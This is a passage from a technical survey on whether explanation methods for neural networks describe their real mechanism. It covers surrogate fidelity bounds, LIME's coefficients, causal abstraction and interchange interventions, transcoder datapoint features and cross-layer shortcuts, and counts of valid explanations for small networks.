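The proof assumes nothing about the network, but it does assume that the surrogate's family contains g. A short decision tree may not express a complicated r, but r is often simple. For example, a patient's age and year of birth carry nearly the same information, so a rule that uses the wrong one is as short as a rule that uses the right one.

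If the reconstruction works only with probability 1 − ε, the same surrogate still has a fidelity of at least 1 − ε. For numerical outputs, suppose the network returns x₁, which has a correlation of ρ with x₂. The best linear surrogate that uses only x₂ then has an R² of ρ². A correlation of 0.99 gives an R² of 0.98, slightly above the average of 0.976 that Liu and Yang's surrogates reached on models for stroke patients. That average therefore cannot establish whether those surrogates use the right inputs.

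Lakkaraju and Bastani deliberately constructed a misleading explanation that still closely matched a model's outputs. Their black box used race and gender, which domain experts wanted it to avoid, and ignored other features the experts wanted it to use. One of the several high-fidelity explanations they built for it did the reverse, using the experts' preferred features and leaving out race and gender.

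*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), a guide to data analysis, warns that explanation models often depend on different variables from the black box for this reason. It also argues that an explanation cannot fully capture how a decision was made, because if it did, it would make the same predictions as the black box and nobody would need the black box. This understates the problem, since g makes the same predictions as h on all the data and is still wrong.

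An analyst can narrow this gap with generated inputs like TREPAN's. If g and h agree on every combination of inputs, then changing any input has the same effect on both, so the surrogate must be right about input reliance. But nobody can test every combination for a network with many inputs, and even a surrogate that agrees on all of them can be wrong about mechanism, as with the two ways of multiplying.

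### Finite samples

Suppose the surrogate and the network disagree on a share p of the inputs in D. The chance that n independent test inputs reveal no disagreement is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that would still pass the test 5% of the time, solve

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

After 3,000 tests without a disagreement, an analyst can be 95% confident that the two models disagree on at most 0.1% of inputs from D. One disagreement among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

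A bound of 0.1% does not rule out rare behaviour that the surrogate misses. Suppose the network does something unusual on one input in a million, perhaps when a particular phrase appears, and the surrogate does not. The chance that 3,000 tests all miss this difference is (1 − 0.000001)³⁰⁰⁰, or 99.7%. The analyst would need about three million tests for a 95% chance of finding it. If the network handles ten million requests a day, users will trigger the behaviour about ten times a day, and anyone who knows the phrase can trigger it at will.

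The bound also holds only if the analyst chooses the surrogate before looking at the test inputs. An analyst who tries 100 surrogates on the same inputs and keeps one that passes has given bad surrogates 100 chances to pass by luck. Adding up those chances raises the bound to ln(100 / 0.05) / n, or about 7.6 / n. For 3,000 tests, the bound is 0.25% instead of 0.1%.

The bound can weaken or no longer hold if the inputs later come from a different distribution. If no input becomes more than w times as likely as before, the disagreement rate can grow at most w-fold. In the hospital example, setting the two entries by coin tosses made mismatched forms ten times as common, and disagreement rose from 5% to 50%, the maximum this rule allows. If the new distribution includes inputs that D never produced, no such w exists, and the tests don't limit how often the surrogate and the network disagree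 on those inputs.

### What LIME's coefficients measure

Like TREPAN, the version of LIME for tables draws each feature separately, which ought to help it tell correlated inputs apart. Whether its coefficients are right is another matter, and Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, investigated this for a target so simple that the right answer is obvious:

h(x) = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a_d x_d + b

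Here a_j is the partial derivative of h with respect to x_j, the rate at which the output changes when x_j alone changes. A good explanation should recover a_j.

For tabular data, LIME first divides each feature's range into bins, by default four with equal shares of the data. In the version that Garreau and von Luxburg analysed, it then draws samples from a normal distribution fitted to the data and weights each one by its closeness to the case being explained, using exp(−distance² / 2ν²), where ν is the *bandwidth*. The surrogate's input for each feature is 1 if the sample is in the same bin as the original case and 0 otherwise.

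With enough samples, their formula for the coefficient of feature j amounts to

β_j ≈ a_j × ( average of x_j inside the bin − average of x_j outside it )

where both averages use LIME's weights. So each coefficient is proportional to the partial derivative, and a feature the target ignores gets a coefficient of zero. However, the factor in brackets differs between features. For the target 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight further inputs that it ignores, LIME gave x₁ a coefficient of about 11.4 and x₂ one of about −4.1. A reader would conclude that x₁ matters nearly three times as much, although the target is equally sensitive to both.

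The factor can even be zero. A small bandwidth centres the weighted samples near the case, and a large one centres them near the average of the data. At some bandwidth in between, the centre may be exactly in the middle of the case's bin. The averages inside and outside the bin are then equal, and the feature vanishes from the explanation however large a_j is. For example, if a feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a case with the value 0.5 is in the bin from 0 to 0.67. A bandwidth of about 0.69 moves the centre to 0.34, the middle of the bin, which deletes the feature. In Garreau and von Luxburg's example, reducing the bandwidth from 1 to 0.53 deleted x₂ but kept x₁. By the same formula, reducing it further would reverse the sign of x₂'s coefficient.

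This cancellation requires the middle of the bin to lie between the case and the average of the data, so it doesn't threaten every feature. It also depends on simplifications in the analysis. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), Garreau and von Luxburg studied the program with its default way of sampling and weighting. For linear targets the bandwidth no longer affects the coefficients there, but the number of bins can do the same damage. The factor is now the average of x_j in the case's own bin minus the mean of the other bins' averages. For a feature spread evenly between −10 and 10, and a case with the value 1, it works out as follows:

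| Number of bins | Average of x_j in each bin | Own bin | Mean of the others | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −7.5, −2.5, 2.5, 7.5 | 2.5 | −0.83 | 3.33 |
| 5 | −8, −4, 0, 4, 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With five bins, the case is in the middle bin and its coefficient is zero. Garreau and von Luxburg ran this experiment with ten such features and a linear target, and increasing the number of bins from four to five brought every coefficient close to zero. The bandwidth still matters for non-linear targets. For a model trained on wine data, one feature's coefficient changed sign as they varied the bandwidth.

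They also proved that LIME gives a coefficient of zero to features the target ignores. This holds even if the target is non-linear, provided its outputs are bounded, LIME draws enough samples, and the fit includes no penalty or preselection of features. A coefficient clearly different from zero is therefore good evidence that the network uses the feature, at least on LIME's artificial inputs, but a coefficient of zero is still poor evidence that the network ignores it.

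Making the neighbourhood very small doesn't solve the problem. In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) explained a random forest's prediction for one wine at several bandwidths, without bins. At a bandwidth of 0.1, every coefficient was zero because nearly all the weight fell on the wine itself, leaving LIME almost nothing to compare it with. Raising the bandwidth from 0.75 to 100 changed which features ranked highest. Their alternative, S-LIME, draws its samples from a continuous region that shrinks with the bandwidth, so for a smooth target its coefficients approach the partial derivatives. But a random forest's output is flat almost everywhere and changes in jumps, so its derivatives are zero wherever they exist. Gaudel and colleagues therefore advise using a wider neighbourhood or a rule-based explanation instead.

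### From one neighbourhood to other inputs

In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) proved a limit on how far a local surrogate can generalise, even if it is right about the derivatives near one case. They first showed that LIME, KernelSHAP and six other methods all fit a simple function to the target in some neighbourhood.

Let G be the family of allowed surrogates and ℓ the measure of error. The distance between the target and the family is the worst error of the best member:

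d(h, G) = min over g in G of ( max over x of ℓ( h(x), g(x) ) )

By the *no-free-lunch theorem* for explanations, if a surrogate g* in G fits h to within some error ε throughout one neighbourhood, there is always another neighbourhood in which its largest error is at least d(h, G). The proof uses the fact that d(h, G) is the worst error over all inputs of the best member of G. Since g* belongs to G, its own worst error is at least as large, and it occurs in any neighbourhood that contains the input where g* makes that error.

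For example, let the target be h(x) = x² for x between −1 and 1, and let G contain all straight lines. The best line overall is the constant 0.5, with an error of at most 0.5. Between x = −0.1 and x = 0.1, the line g(x) = 0 is far better, with an error of at most 0.01, but its error at x = 1 is 1.

The theorem is weaker than its name suggests, because the bad neighbourhood may be far from any input the analyst cares about, and a surrogate may still fit many other neighbourhoods well. If the target belongs to G, the distance is zero and the theorem rules out nothing. Han and colleagues use this case to test explanation methods, since a method that fits linear surrogates should be able to recover a linear target exactly. They also point out that fitting a surrogate with binary inputs to a target with continuous ones, as LIME does, isn't really function approximation. Garreau and von Luxburg's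 example with five bins shows how badly such a fit can fail.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) reach a more pessimistic result in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They start from the set of functions that an outsider thinks the target might be. Learning the target's output for one case rules out some of these functions, and an explanation of that output may rule out more. They count the explanation as informative only if it makes the remaining set less complex. They measure complexity by how well the functions in a set can fit random labels (*Rademacher complexity*).

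If the target could be any differentiable function, the gradient at one point (the list of all its partial derivatives there) is not informative in this sense. Intuitively, one can bend almost any smooth function in a tiny region around that point until it has the required output and gradient. This hardly changes the function elsewhere, so the functions that match both can still fit random labels as well as the full set could. Günther and colleagues prove a similar result for explanations based on Shapley values when the target could be any decision tree.

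Explanations can become informative under assumptions about the target function. If a function's slope can change by at most C per unit of distance, a straight line that matches its value and slope at the explained input is wrong by at most Cr²/2 at distance r from that input. With C = 1 and r = 0.2, the error is at most 0.02. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients become informative when the target's gradients and curvature are low, and that Shapley values become informative when the target is built from shallow trees. A developer could also vouch that the explanation holds throughout a region instead of at a single point.

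They find it hard to see how current local explanations could satisfy the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act. That legal conclusion goes further than the theorems do. A trained network is not an arbitrary differentiable function, and LIME averages over a region, so the result about a gradient at one point doesn't directly apply to it. Still, an auditor who receives only a gradient can't tell how far from the case it explains it remains useful.

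### Interventions on internal values

An analyst with access to the network's internal values can test an account of its mechanism more directly by changing those values and observing the effects. Many such tests are based on the theory of *causal abstraction*. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if one can translate the network's internal states into the algorithm's variables so that changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding states in the network.

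The usual experiment is an *interchange intervention*. The analyst runs the network on one input, the base, but sets part of its internal state to the value that part takes on another input, the source. If that part holds one of the algorithm's variables, the network's output should match what the algorithm would return after the same swap.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a puzzle from animal psychology. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm checks whether the first pair matches (S₁), then whether the second does (S₂), and answers "yes" if S₁ = S₂.

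| Run | First pair | Second pair | S₁ | S₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | circle, circle | star, square | match | differ | no |
| Source | circle, square | star, star | differ | match | no |
| Base with S₁ from the source | circle, circle | star, square | differ | differ | yes |

Both ordinary runs end in "no", yet a network that uses this algorithm should answer "yes" after the swap. There is no particular reason to expect that from a network that had memorised the answers. Analysts repeat the swap with many pairs of inputs and report how often the network's answer matches the algorithm's, a score called *interchange intervention accuracy*. In principle, these swaps can also distinguish the two ways of multiplying, because only the school method has a carried digit to swap.

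The analyst also has to find S₁ in the network. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand in which one hidden unit computes x₁ − x₂ and another x₂ − x₁, with negative results set to zero. The two units are equal exactly when the first pair matches, so together they hold S₁. Trained networks rarely store variables this neatly, so analysts use an *alignment map*, an invertible function φ that rewrites a layer's values in new coordinates. They swap some of the new coordinates, convert the result back with φ⁻¹ and run the rest of the network. Training adjusts φ to maximize the score. For a network trained on the matching puzzle, rotating the coordinates was enough to find the algorithm's variables.

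### Alignment maps that fit any algorithm

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be a rotation or even linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens when φ can be any invertible function. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same values in any layer, so every layer preserves all information about the input.
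- In every layer, some setting of the values leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a spare unit in each layer.
- The network solves the task correctly on every input.

Under these assumptions, for any algorithm that solves the same task as the network, some alignment map gives an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. So even perfect accuracy cannot identify the network's algorithm unless the analyst restricts the map.

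The proof makes φ behave like a lookup table. Since a layer's values identify the input, φ can recover the input from them, compute the algorithm's variable for it, and write that variable into one coordinate. It keeps the remaining information in the spare coordinates. After the swap, φ⁻¹ looks up the algorithm's new output and returns a setting of the layer that makes the rest of the network produce that output. The third assumption guarantees that such a setting exists. In effect, the map runs the algorithm, and the network only converts the final setting into an output. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

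They argue that the assumptions are reasonable but do not always hold. The second holds almost surely for transformers, the design behind current language models, when their weights are random and the arithmetic is exact. The third can fail in a network whose last layer is too narrow to produce every output.

Their experiments suggest that the problem also arises in practice. On the matching puzzle, linear maps were much less accurate in a small network's third layer than in its earlier ones, which might lead an analyst to conclude that the variables are easier to find in the earlier layers. But flexible non-linear maps were almost perfectly accurate in every layer. The same kind of map reached more than 80% accuracy even on an untrained network with random weights.

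Sutter and colleagues then tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The proposed algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded the order of the names. Non-linear maps matched this algorithm perfectly to models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The theorem doesn't cover these models, because it assumes that the network solves the task. With linear maps, the scores followed the models' real performance more closely, though they sometimes still exceeded it.

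One proposed algorithm for the matching puzzle copies the first object into its variable and works out the answer from there. Its accuracy stayed around 50% with every kind of map, even though the theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists. Accuracy on the mango task was also low when the test sentences contained names that were missing from the map's training data.

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting choice the *non-linear representation dilemma*. Restricting φ to linear functions blocks the lookup-table trick, but it may miss variables that a network stores non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that do this when they learn to repeat sequences. With more flexible maps, researchers would find such variables, but they would also find algorithms the network doesn't use, and there is no agreed limit on how flexible the maps should be.

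In their reply, Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They even say that the network implements all of these algorithms in a minimal sense, because the map lets an analyst fully control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every implementation is a good explanation. People usually want to know what the network will do with new inputs or after further training, rather than to explain a fixed list of inputs and outputs. Someone who solves the matching puzzle by judging sameness should also be able to solve it for pairs of arrows once they can tell up from down, whereas a lookup table built from circles and stars can't be used to predict answers about arrows. Geiger and colleagues argue that an explanation generalises only if the map is restricted to structure that the network itself uses when it processes new inputs.

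Sutter and colleagues' failure with unseen names supports this reply, because it shows that testing on new inputs can expose a map that performs the algorithm itself. Geiger and colleagues also cite evidence that variables located with linear maps help predict whether a language model will perform well on unfamiliar versions of a task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira. Their emphasis on how hard Sutter and colleagues found it to learn the required maps is less convincing. The maps were hard to learn for the copying algorithm, but on the mango task a map with eight layers was nearly perfect throughout the model's training. Geiger and colleagues also don't specify which maps to allow, and they expect the answer to vary with the kind of network and task.

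Linearity alone is probably not the right restriction. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives conditions under which even linear maps can join causally unrelated features and make them imitate the variable an analyst is looking for. In one experiment, a linear map more flexible than a rotation created a pathway by which the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations were too restrictive to find anything meaningful on some of the harder tasks. The paper still recommends more flexible maps when simple ones fail, provided that researchers check whether the network uses each pathway they find or the map created it.

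## Experiments where the true mechanism is known

The proofs show that a surrogate can match a network's outputs perfectly while misdescribing its mechanism, but they don't show whether ordinary training would ever produce such a surrogate. Researchers can test this by building a network whose mechanism they know, fitting a surrogate to it in the usual way and comparing the surrogate's mechanism with the known one.

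### One repeated data point

Olah did this for transcoders, using a network that returns the absolute value of each of its inputs. It needs two units per input:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

If xᵢ is −0.4, the first unit gives 0 and the second gives 0.4. Each output depends on only one input. In the training data, every input was either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder fitted to this data learned almost exactly the same units as the network, so transcoders can get a mechanism right.

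Olah then made 5% of the training data copies of a single point p, which has the value 1 for the first three inputs and 0 for all the others. The network does nothing special with p, but the transcoder learned a new feature that adds

p · ReLU( w (p·x) − b )

to the output, where w and b are learned constants. With w = 1 and b = 2, for example, the feature is active only when the first three inputs add up to more than 2, and at p it sets each of the first three outputs to 1. Olah calls this a *datapoint feature*. The ordinary features for those three inputs shifted so that they stayed off at p, where they would otherwise have doubled the output.

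The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. At p, an account that copies the network's mechanism has three active features, while an account with the datapoint feature has only one. If p makes up 5% of the data, memorising it lowers the average number of active features per training example by 0.1. Both accounts reproduce the output at p, so the reconstruction loss there doesn't favour the right one. Olah varied the share of repeated data and the strength of the penalty, and found that their product determines whether datapoint features form.

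To detect them, Olah scored each feature f by

m(f) = ReLU( y_f(p) · p̂ − max over j of y_f(p)ⱼ )

where y_f(p) is what the feature adds to the output at p, p̂ is p scaled to length 1, and j runs over the first three outputs. A feature that adds 1 to all three scores √3 − 1, or about 0.73. One that adds 1 to a single output scores zero. Olah describes this as a crude measure.

Datapoint features can be correct, since networks do memorise some of their training data and a transcoder should show this. Here, however, only the transcoder memorises, which leads to wrong predictions near p. If the first input falls from 1 to 0.9, the network's first three outputs become 0.9, 1 and 1. The datapoint feature gives 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, as if every output depended on all three inputs.

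### Matching Jacobians

Olah's proposed remedy uses this difference. A layer's *Jacobian* J is the table of its partial derivatives, where the entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes with input j. For the first three inputs and outputs at p, the two Jacobians are:

| | Network | Datapoint feature (w = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Output 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
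| Output 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

*Jacobian matching* adds a penalty for the squared differences between the entries:

‖ J_MLP − J_Transcoder ‖²

In the example, six entries differ by 1, so the penalty is 6. Computing every entry for a real layer would cost too much. Olah instead draws a random vector v and uses

K · ‖ J_MLP v − J_Transcoder v ‖²

which has the same average for a suitable constant K. The product J v is the change in output for a small step in the direction v, and a program can calculate it without working out the whole table.

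With this penalty, the datapoint feature disappeared. The features for the first three inputs remained slightly mixed with one another, so the match to the true mechanism was close but imperfect.

Olah argues that the Jacobian is a sensible target because it depends on a layer's mechanism and not on how the layer is written down. Reordering the units, or doubling a unit's input weights while halving its output weights, leaves the Jacobian unchanged. But a transcoder might match the Jacobian and incur little penalty on total activation by learning features with large weights and very negative constants b, which have steep gradients but are only weakly active. A penalty that roughly counts active features, like the one Olah used, makes this harder.

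An exact match might not be desirable in a real model. If a network spreads one meaningful feature over ten neurons that also serve other purposes, Olah expects its Jacobian to contain one strong pattern for that feature and nine faint ones left over from the sharing. A transcoder that matched the Jacobian exactly would copy the nine leftovers too. Olah's note is informal and tests the remedy only on this toy problem. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) still describes the remedy as a proposed solution.

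### A surrogate that skips a step

Olah's single-layer transcoder cannot misrepresent how one layer depends on another, but a cross-layer transcoder can, because its features may write directly to later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, demonstrates the problem on a network with hand-set weights.

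The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is +1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is. Four units in the first layer compare the pairs, and one unit in the second layer combines the results. Here are its steps when a and d are true and b and c are false:

| Layer | Unit | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | e = ReLU(a − b − 1) | ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 |
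| 1 | f = ReLU(b − a − 1) | ReLU(−1 − 1 − 1) = 0 |
| 1 | g = ReLU(c − d − 1) | ReLU(−1 − 1 − 1) = 0 |
| 1 | h = ReLU(d − c − 1) | ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 |
| 2 | i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1) | ReLU(2 − 1) = 1 |

Unit e is 1 because a and b differ, and unit h is 1 because c and d differ. Since both units are 1, i is 1. If only one pair differed, the sum of e and h would be 1 and i would be 0.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reproduced the output of both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Each first-layer feature has one set of decoder weights for the first layer's output and another for the second layer's. For the input in the table, a single feature sets e and h through the first set and i through the second. The surrogate therefore computes i directly from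 a, b, c and d.

It is easy to see how one layer can do the work of two. The feature

t = ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3)

is 1 for the input in the table and 0 for the other 15. Three more like it cover the other inputs for which the expression is true, and the sum of the four equals i in every case. What the transcoder learned was a less tidy lookup table, with eight working features. Four respond to the true cases. The others each detect a pair whose values agree, and they cancel any unwanted output.

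| Input pairs that differ | Number of inputs | e + f + g + h | i | Surrogate's active features, layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One | 8 | 1 | 0 | 2 or 3 | 0 |
| Neither | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 or 3 | 0 |

An intervention on the network shows that this account is wrong. Removing the second-layer unit, or cutting its connection from e, f, g and h, stops the network from giving the correct answer. On the surrogate's account, cutting that connection should change nothing. Ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, also reproduced all 16 cases, but their second-layer features take input only from e, f, g and h, as the real unit does.

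### Why the loss rewards the shortcut

For the input in the first table, an account with one feature per active unit would need three active features, for e, h and i, while the lookup table needs one. A shallow imitation of a deep computation usually takes many more units, but the sparsity penalty depends on how many features are active at a time. A lookup table can be very large and still activate only an entry or two for any given input.

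Writing to extra layers is also cheap. In Anthropic's version of the loss, the penalty on a feature grows with the length of all its decoder vectors joined end to end. If a feature writes to N layers with a vector of length r for each, that length is

√( r² + r² + … + r² ) = r√N

whereas N separate features, one per layer, would have a total length of rN. For 12 layers, the figures are about 3.5r and 12r. Some cross-layer transcoders simply keep a fixed number of the strongest features, and there the additional vectors cost nothing at all.

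The researchers suggest adding up the lengths separately for each layer, which would remove the discount. They had not tried this, but someone in the forum discussion had tried it on the language model Qwen 3 and reported that it made little difference to how active features were spread over the layers. Another suggestion is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, perhaps five. That would prevent long jumps, though a surrogate could still skip steps within those layers.

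### Indirect evidence from language models

If the loss favours shortcuts in real models too, a cross-layer transcoder should do much of its computation in the early layers. The researchers trained one on GPT-2 small, and a set of per-layer transcoders for comparison. In the cross-layer transcoder, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer, so the imbalance doesn't seem to come from GPT-2 itself.

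The pattern is weaker in a larger model. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) allowed 360 active features per token in a cross-layer transcoder for Qwen3-8B and let training distribute them over 36 layers. An even split would be 10 per layer. Layer 3 received 13.8, although early layers are easy to reconstruct, and the last layer received 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues link the early surplus to how easily early features can write to later layers. But the peak, 14.4, was in layer 16, where reconstruction is hardest. Early features evidently perform some of the later layers' computation in this model, but not all of it.

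The workshop study also compared attribution graphs for Google's Gemma 2 2B on a few dozen prompts. Every layer contributed a similar amount to the model's top prediction in graphs built with per-layer transcoders, but nearly all of the contribution came from the first two layers when the graphs were built with a cross-layer transcoder. The researchers used existing transcoders from different sources for this comparison, so differences in training may explain part of the gap.

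One prompt comes from the MIT licence, a standard text in software, which contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma predicts "sell" with near certainty. In the per-layer graph, two groups of features produce this prediction together. One promotes forms of the word "sell", and the other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. The cross-layer graph has no counterpart to the second group. Its features for "sell" connect mostly to early features that identify particular tokens, which suggests that Gemma has memorised the text and uses no general knowledge of grammar.

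The researchers tested the verb features on Gemma itself. Suppressing them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a licence they had made up. The features also appeared in 11 of 20 new prompts that listed present-tense verbs and in none of 20 control prompts. This is decent evidence that Gemma uses something the cross-layer graph leaves out, but it doesn't show how Gemma completes the licence. The researchers concede that the model may use a lookup table there, in which case the intermediate step exists only in the per-layer transcoders.

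### Does it matter if the outputs are right?

The LessWrong commenter who cared only about wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs asked the researchers to find such inputs for the toy network and suggested trying values other than +1 and −1.

This would not necessarily expose the shortcut. The lookup table made of four features like t agrees with the network for all inputs between −1 and 1, fractions included. One has to go outside that range to tell them apart. With a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 0, the network gives 1 and the lookup table gives 0. (The eight features that training produced might fail sooner.)

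The researchers replied that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions on new inputs, and gave the multiplication example. A second commenter thought a faithful surrogate should be possible with one layer, because one layer can compute the whole function. The researchers disagreed because the network has two steps and the surrogate is meant to show them.

The first commenter's standard is reasonable for someone who will only run the network unmodified, but the surrogate's account makes a false prediction about an intervention on the toy network. Setting e to zero in the example above changes the network's answer from 1 to 0, while the surrogate implies that it stays at 1.

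### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

The mechanism of a hand-built network is known in advance. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, instead trained a network to compute XOR. With two hidden layers of three units, it was small enough that they could list the candidate explanations and count how many passed the field's usual tests. They did this in two ways.

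First they looked for *circuits*, subsets of the network's units and connections. They ran each one as if it were a complete network, and called it perfect if it computed XOR without error. They found 85 perfect circuits. They then tried to interpret each of these by assigning a logic gate to every unit, so that the unit's high and low values always matched the gate's output. The perfect circuits had 45,543 valid interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 each.

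A single unit can be interpreted as more than one gate, depending on which of its values are counted as high. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in another XOR network. In that circuit, two first-layer units each have their highest value when both inputs are 0, a middle value when one input is 1 and their lowest value when both are 1. Each unit computes NOR ("neither") if the dividing line is above the middle value and NAND ("not both") if it is below. In half of the interpretations, the first unit is NAND and the second is NOR, and in the other half the reverse is true.

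The second method started from the algorithm. The researchers took two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and searched for groups of units that could hold the intermediate results, testing each candidate with interchange interventions. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm, so the tests failed to single out one explanation. These mappings only divided units' values into ranges, whereas Sutter and colleagues had needed elaborate non-linear maps to fit the wrong algorithm to a network.

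The totals overstate the disagreement somewhat. The second network's list of matching formulas includes both "not (A and B), and (A or B)" and "not ((A and B) or not (A or B))". These are the same calculation in the same units, with the intermediate results negated, so many readers would count them as one explanation. The interpretations that swap NAND and NOR between units are harder to reconcile, because they imply different effects if one of the units failed.

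Larger networks had far more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit figures are lower bounds because Méloux and colleagues left out circuits that used most of the network.

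Training on more tasks, by contrast, reduced the number of explanations per network. In networks with three units per hidden layer, that number fell as the number of logic gates they had to compute at once rose from one to four, with no clear change after that. Méloux and colleagues had expected a drop, because a network with more tasks has fewer spare units for each one.

They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could not list all the circuits in this network, but they found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers. If the rest of the network contains any valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

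Méloux and colleagues leave open that some of these explanations are useful. An explanation that predicts a network's behaviour and helps people control it may be good enough, even if others fit equally well. Physicists, for example, use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics and get the same predictions from each. But preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one in these experiments, and an analyst who stops at the first circuit that passes the tests has no reason to think it is the only one.

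### LIME against known formulas

LIME's explanations are more modest, describing only which inputs matter to one prediction, and researchers can check them wherever they know the model's formula. ReLU networks are convenient for this because their output is an exact weighted sum of the inputs as long as the same units stay active.

Sun, Sudjianto and Zhang, in *Evaluating Perturbation-based Post-hoc Explainer Fidelity Using Inherently Interpretable Models*, extracted these sums from small networks trained on German credit data. For 50 cases, they compared the five most important inputs in the exact formula with the top five from LIME and from KernelSHAP. As the networks became more complex, both methods did worse and disagreed more with each other. For a network with 634 linear pieces, LIME put an average of 0.64 of the five inputs in the right position, and KernelSHAP 0.94.

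Part of this decline comes from treating the network's exact formula at each case as the correct answer. In a network with hundreds of pieces, that formula may hold only in a tiny region around the case, while LIME samples a wider area and averages over many pieces. A low score then means that LIME doesn't recover the formula at that point, but its coefficients could still summarize the surrounding area fairly. The most complex networks had also overfitted their data, so a careful developer would probably not have used them. On simpler networks for ten datasets, the weighted rank correlation between LIME's ranking of the inputs and the true ranking ranged from 0.56 to 0.998. Sun and colleagues could not have predicted which datasets LIME would do well on.

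Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, used models that add up known terms, such as

F(x) = x₁ + e^(x₄) + log(x₁x₄) + x₄/x₁

They generated 2,000 such formulas and compared each explanation with the true contributions. When a term involves two inputs, as x₄/x₁ does, they scored the inputs' contributions together, so an explanation wasn't penalized for dividing the total differently between them. Even so, every method's errors grew with the number of inputs and interactions in the formula. LIME returned no explanation for many of the formulas.

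They repeated the test on real data, with models built to have the same additive structure. The error in this table is 0 if an explanation gives the inputs' contributions in the right proportions and 1 if its contributions are unrelated to the model's. The last column is the rank correlation between how well explanations predicted the model's output and how accurate their contributions were.

| Data and model | LIME error | SHAP error | Correlation |
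|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, smooth additive model | 0.709 | 0.001 | 0.995 |
| House prices, neural network | 0.182 | 0.001 | 0.351 |
| Credit risk, smooth additive model | 0.949 | 0.003 | 0.200 |
| Credit risk, neural network | 0.193 | 0.001 | 0.800 |
| Handwritten digits, neural network | 0.253 | 0.049 | 0.410 |

The last column shows that higher fidelity to the output usually went with a more accurate account of the mechanism, but the link ranged from almost perfect to very weak. Without the true formula, an analyst would not know how strong the link was.

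The gap between LIME and SHAP is less informative. SHAP estimates Shapley values. When a function is a sum of separate terms, each term's Shapley value is its own contribution, measured from its average, so this test suits SHAP by construction. LIME supplies a slope, which Carmichael and Scheirer multiply by the input's value. This can lower LIME's score even when its slope is exactly right. For the term x² at x = 1, for example, the slope is 2 and the product is 2, but the true contribution is 1.

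LIME can misdescribe even a linear model. *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff* (2021) gives an example using logistic regression on clinical text. The model adds up a weight for each word, so its important words are known. SHAP's list of important words differed from the true list by one word, while LIME's shared only two words with it, "intubated" and "unrespons". This is a single example, but it is consistent with a proof by Garreau and von Luxburg that the surrogate in the tabular version of LIME generally cannot fit the model perfectly around a case, even if the model is linear.

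A model trained on data with a planted rule may learn a different rule that fits the data just as well. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, therefore set the weights of their main test networks by hand. In one network, certain inputs add the same amount to the score of every class. The network's last step turns scores into probabilities using only the differences between them, so these inputs have no effect on the result, and a correct explanation must give them no credit. In another network, some inputs cancel the effect of others, as when a normal temperature stops being reassuring because the patient has just taken a drug that lowers fever. Lee and colleagues compare their tests to the unit tests that programmers write for individual functions. By running them, they also found that a popular software library had implemented one explanation method incorrectly, or at least differently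 from what they expected.

### From small networks to large ones

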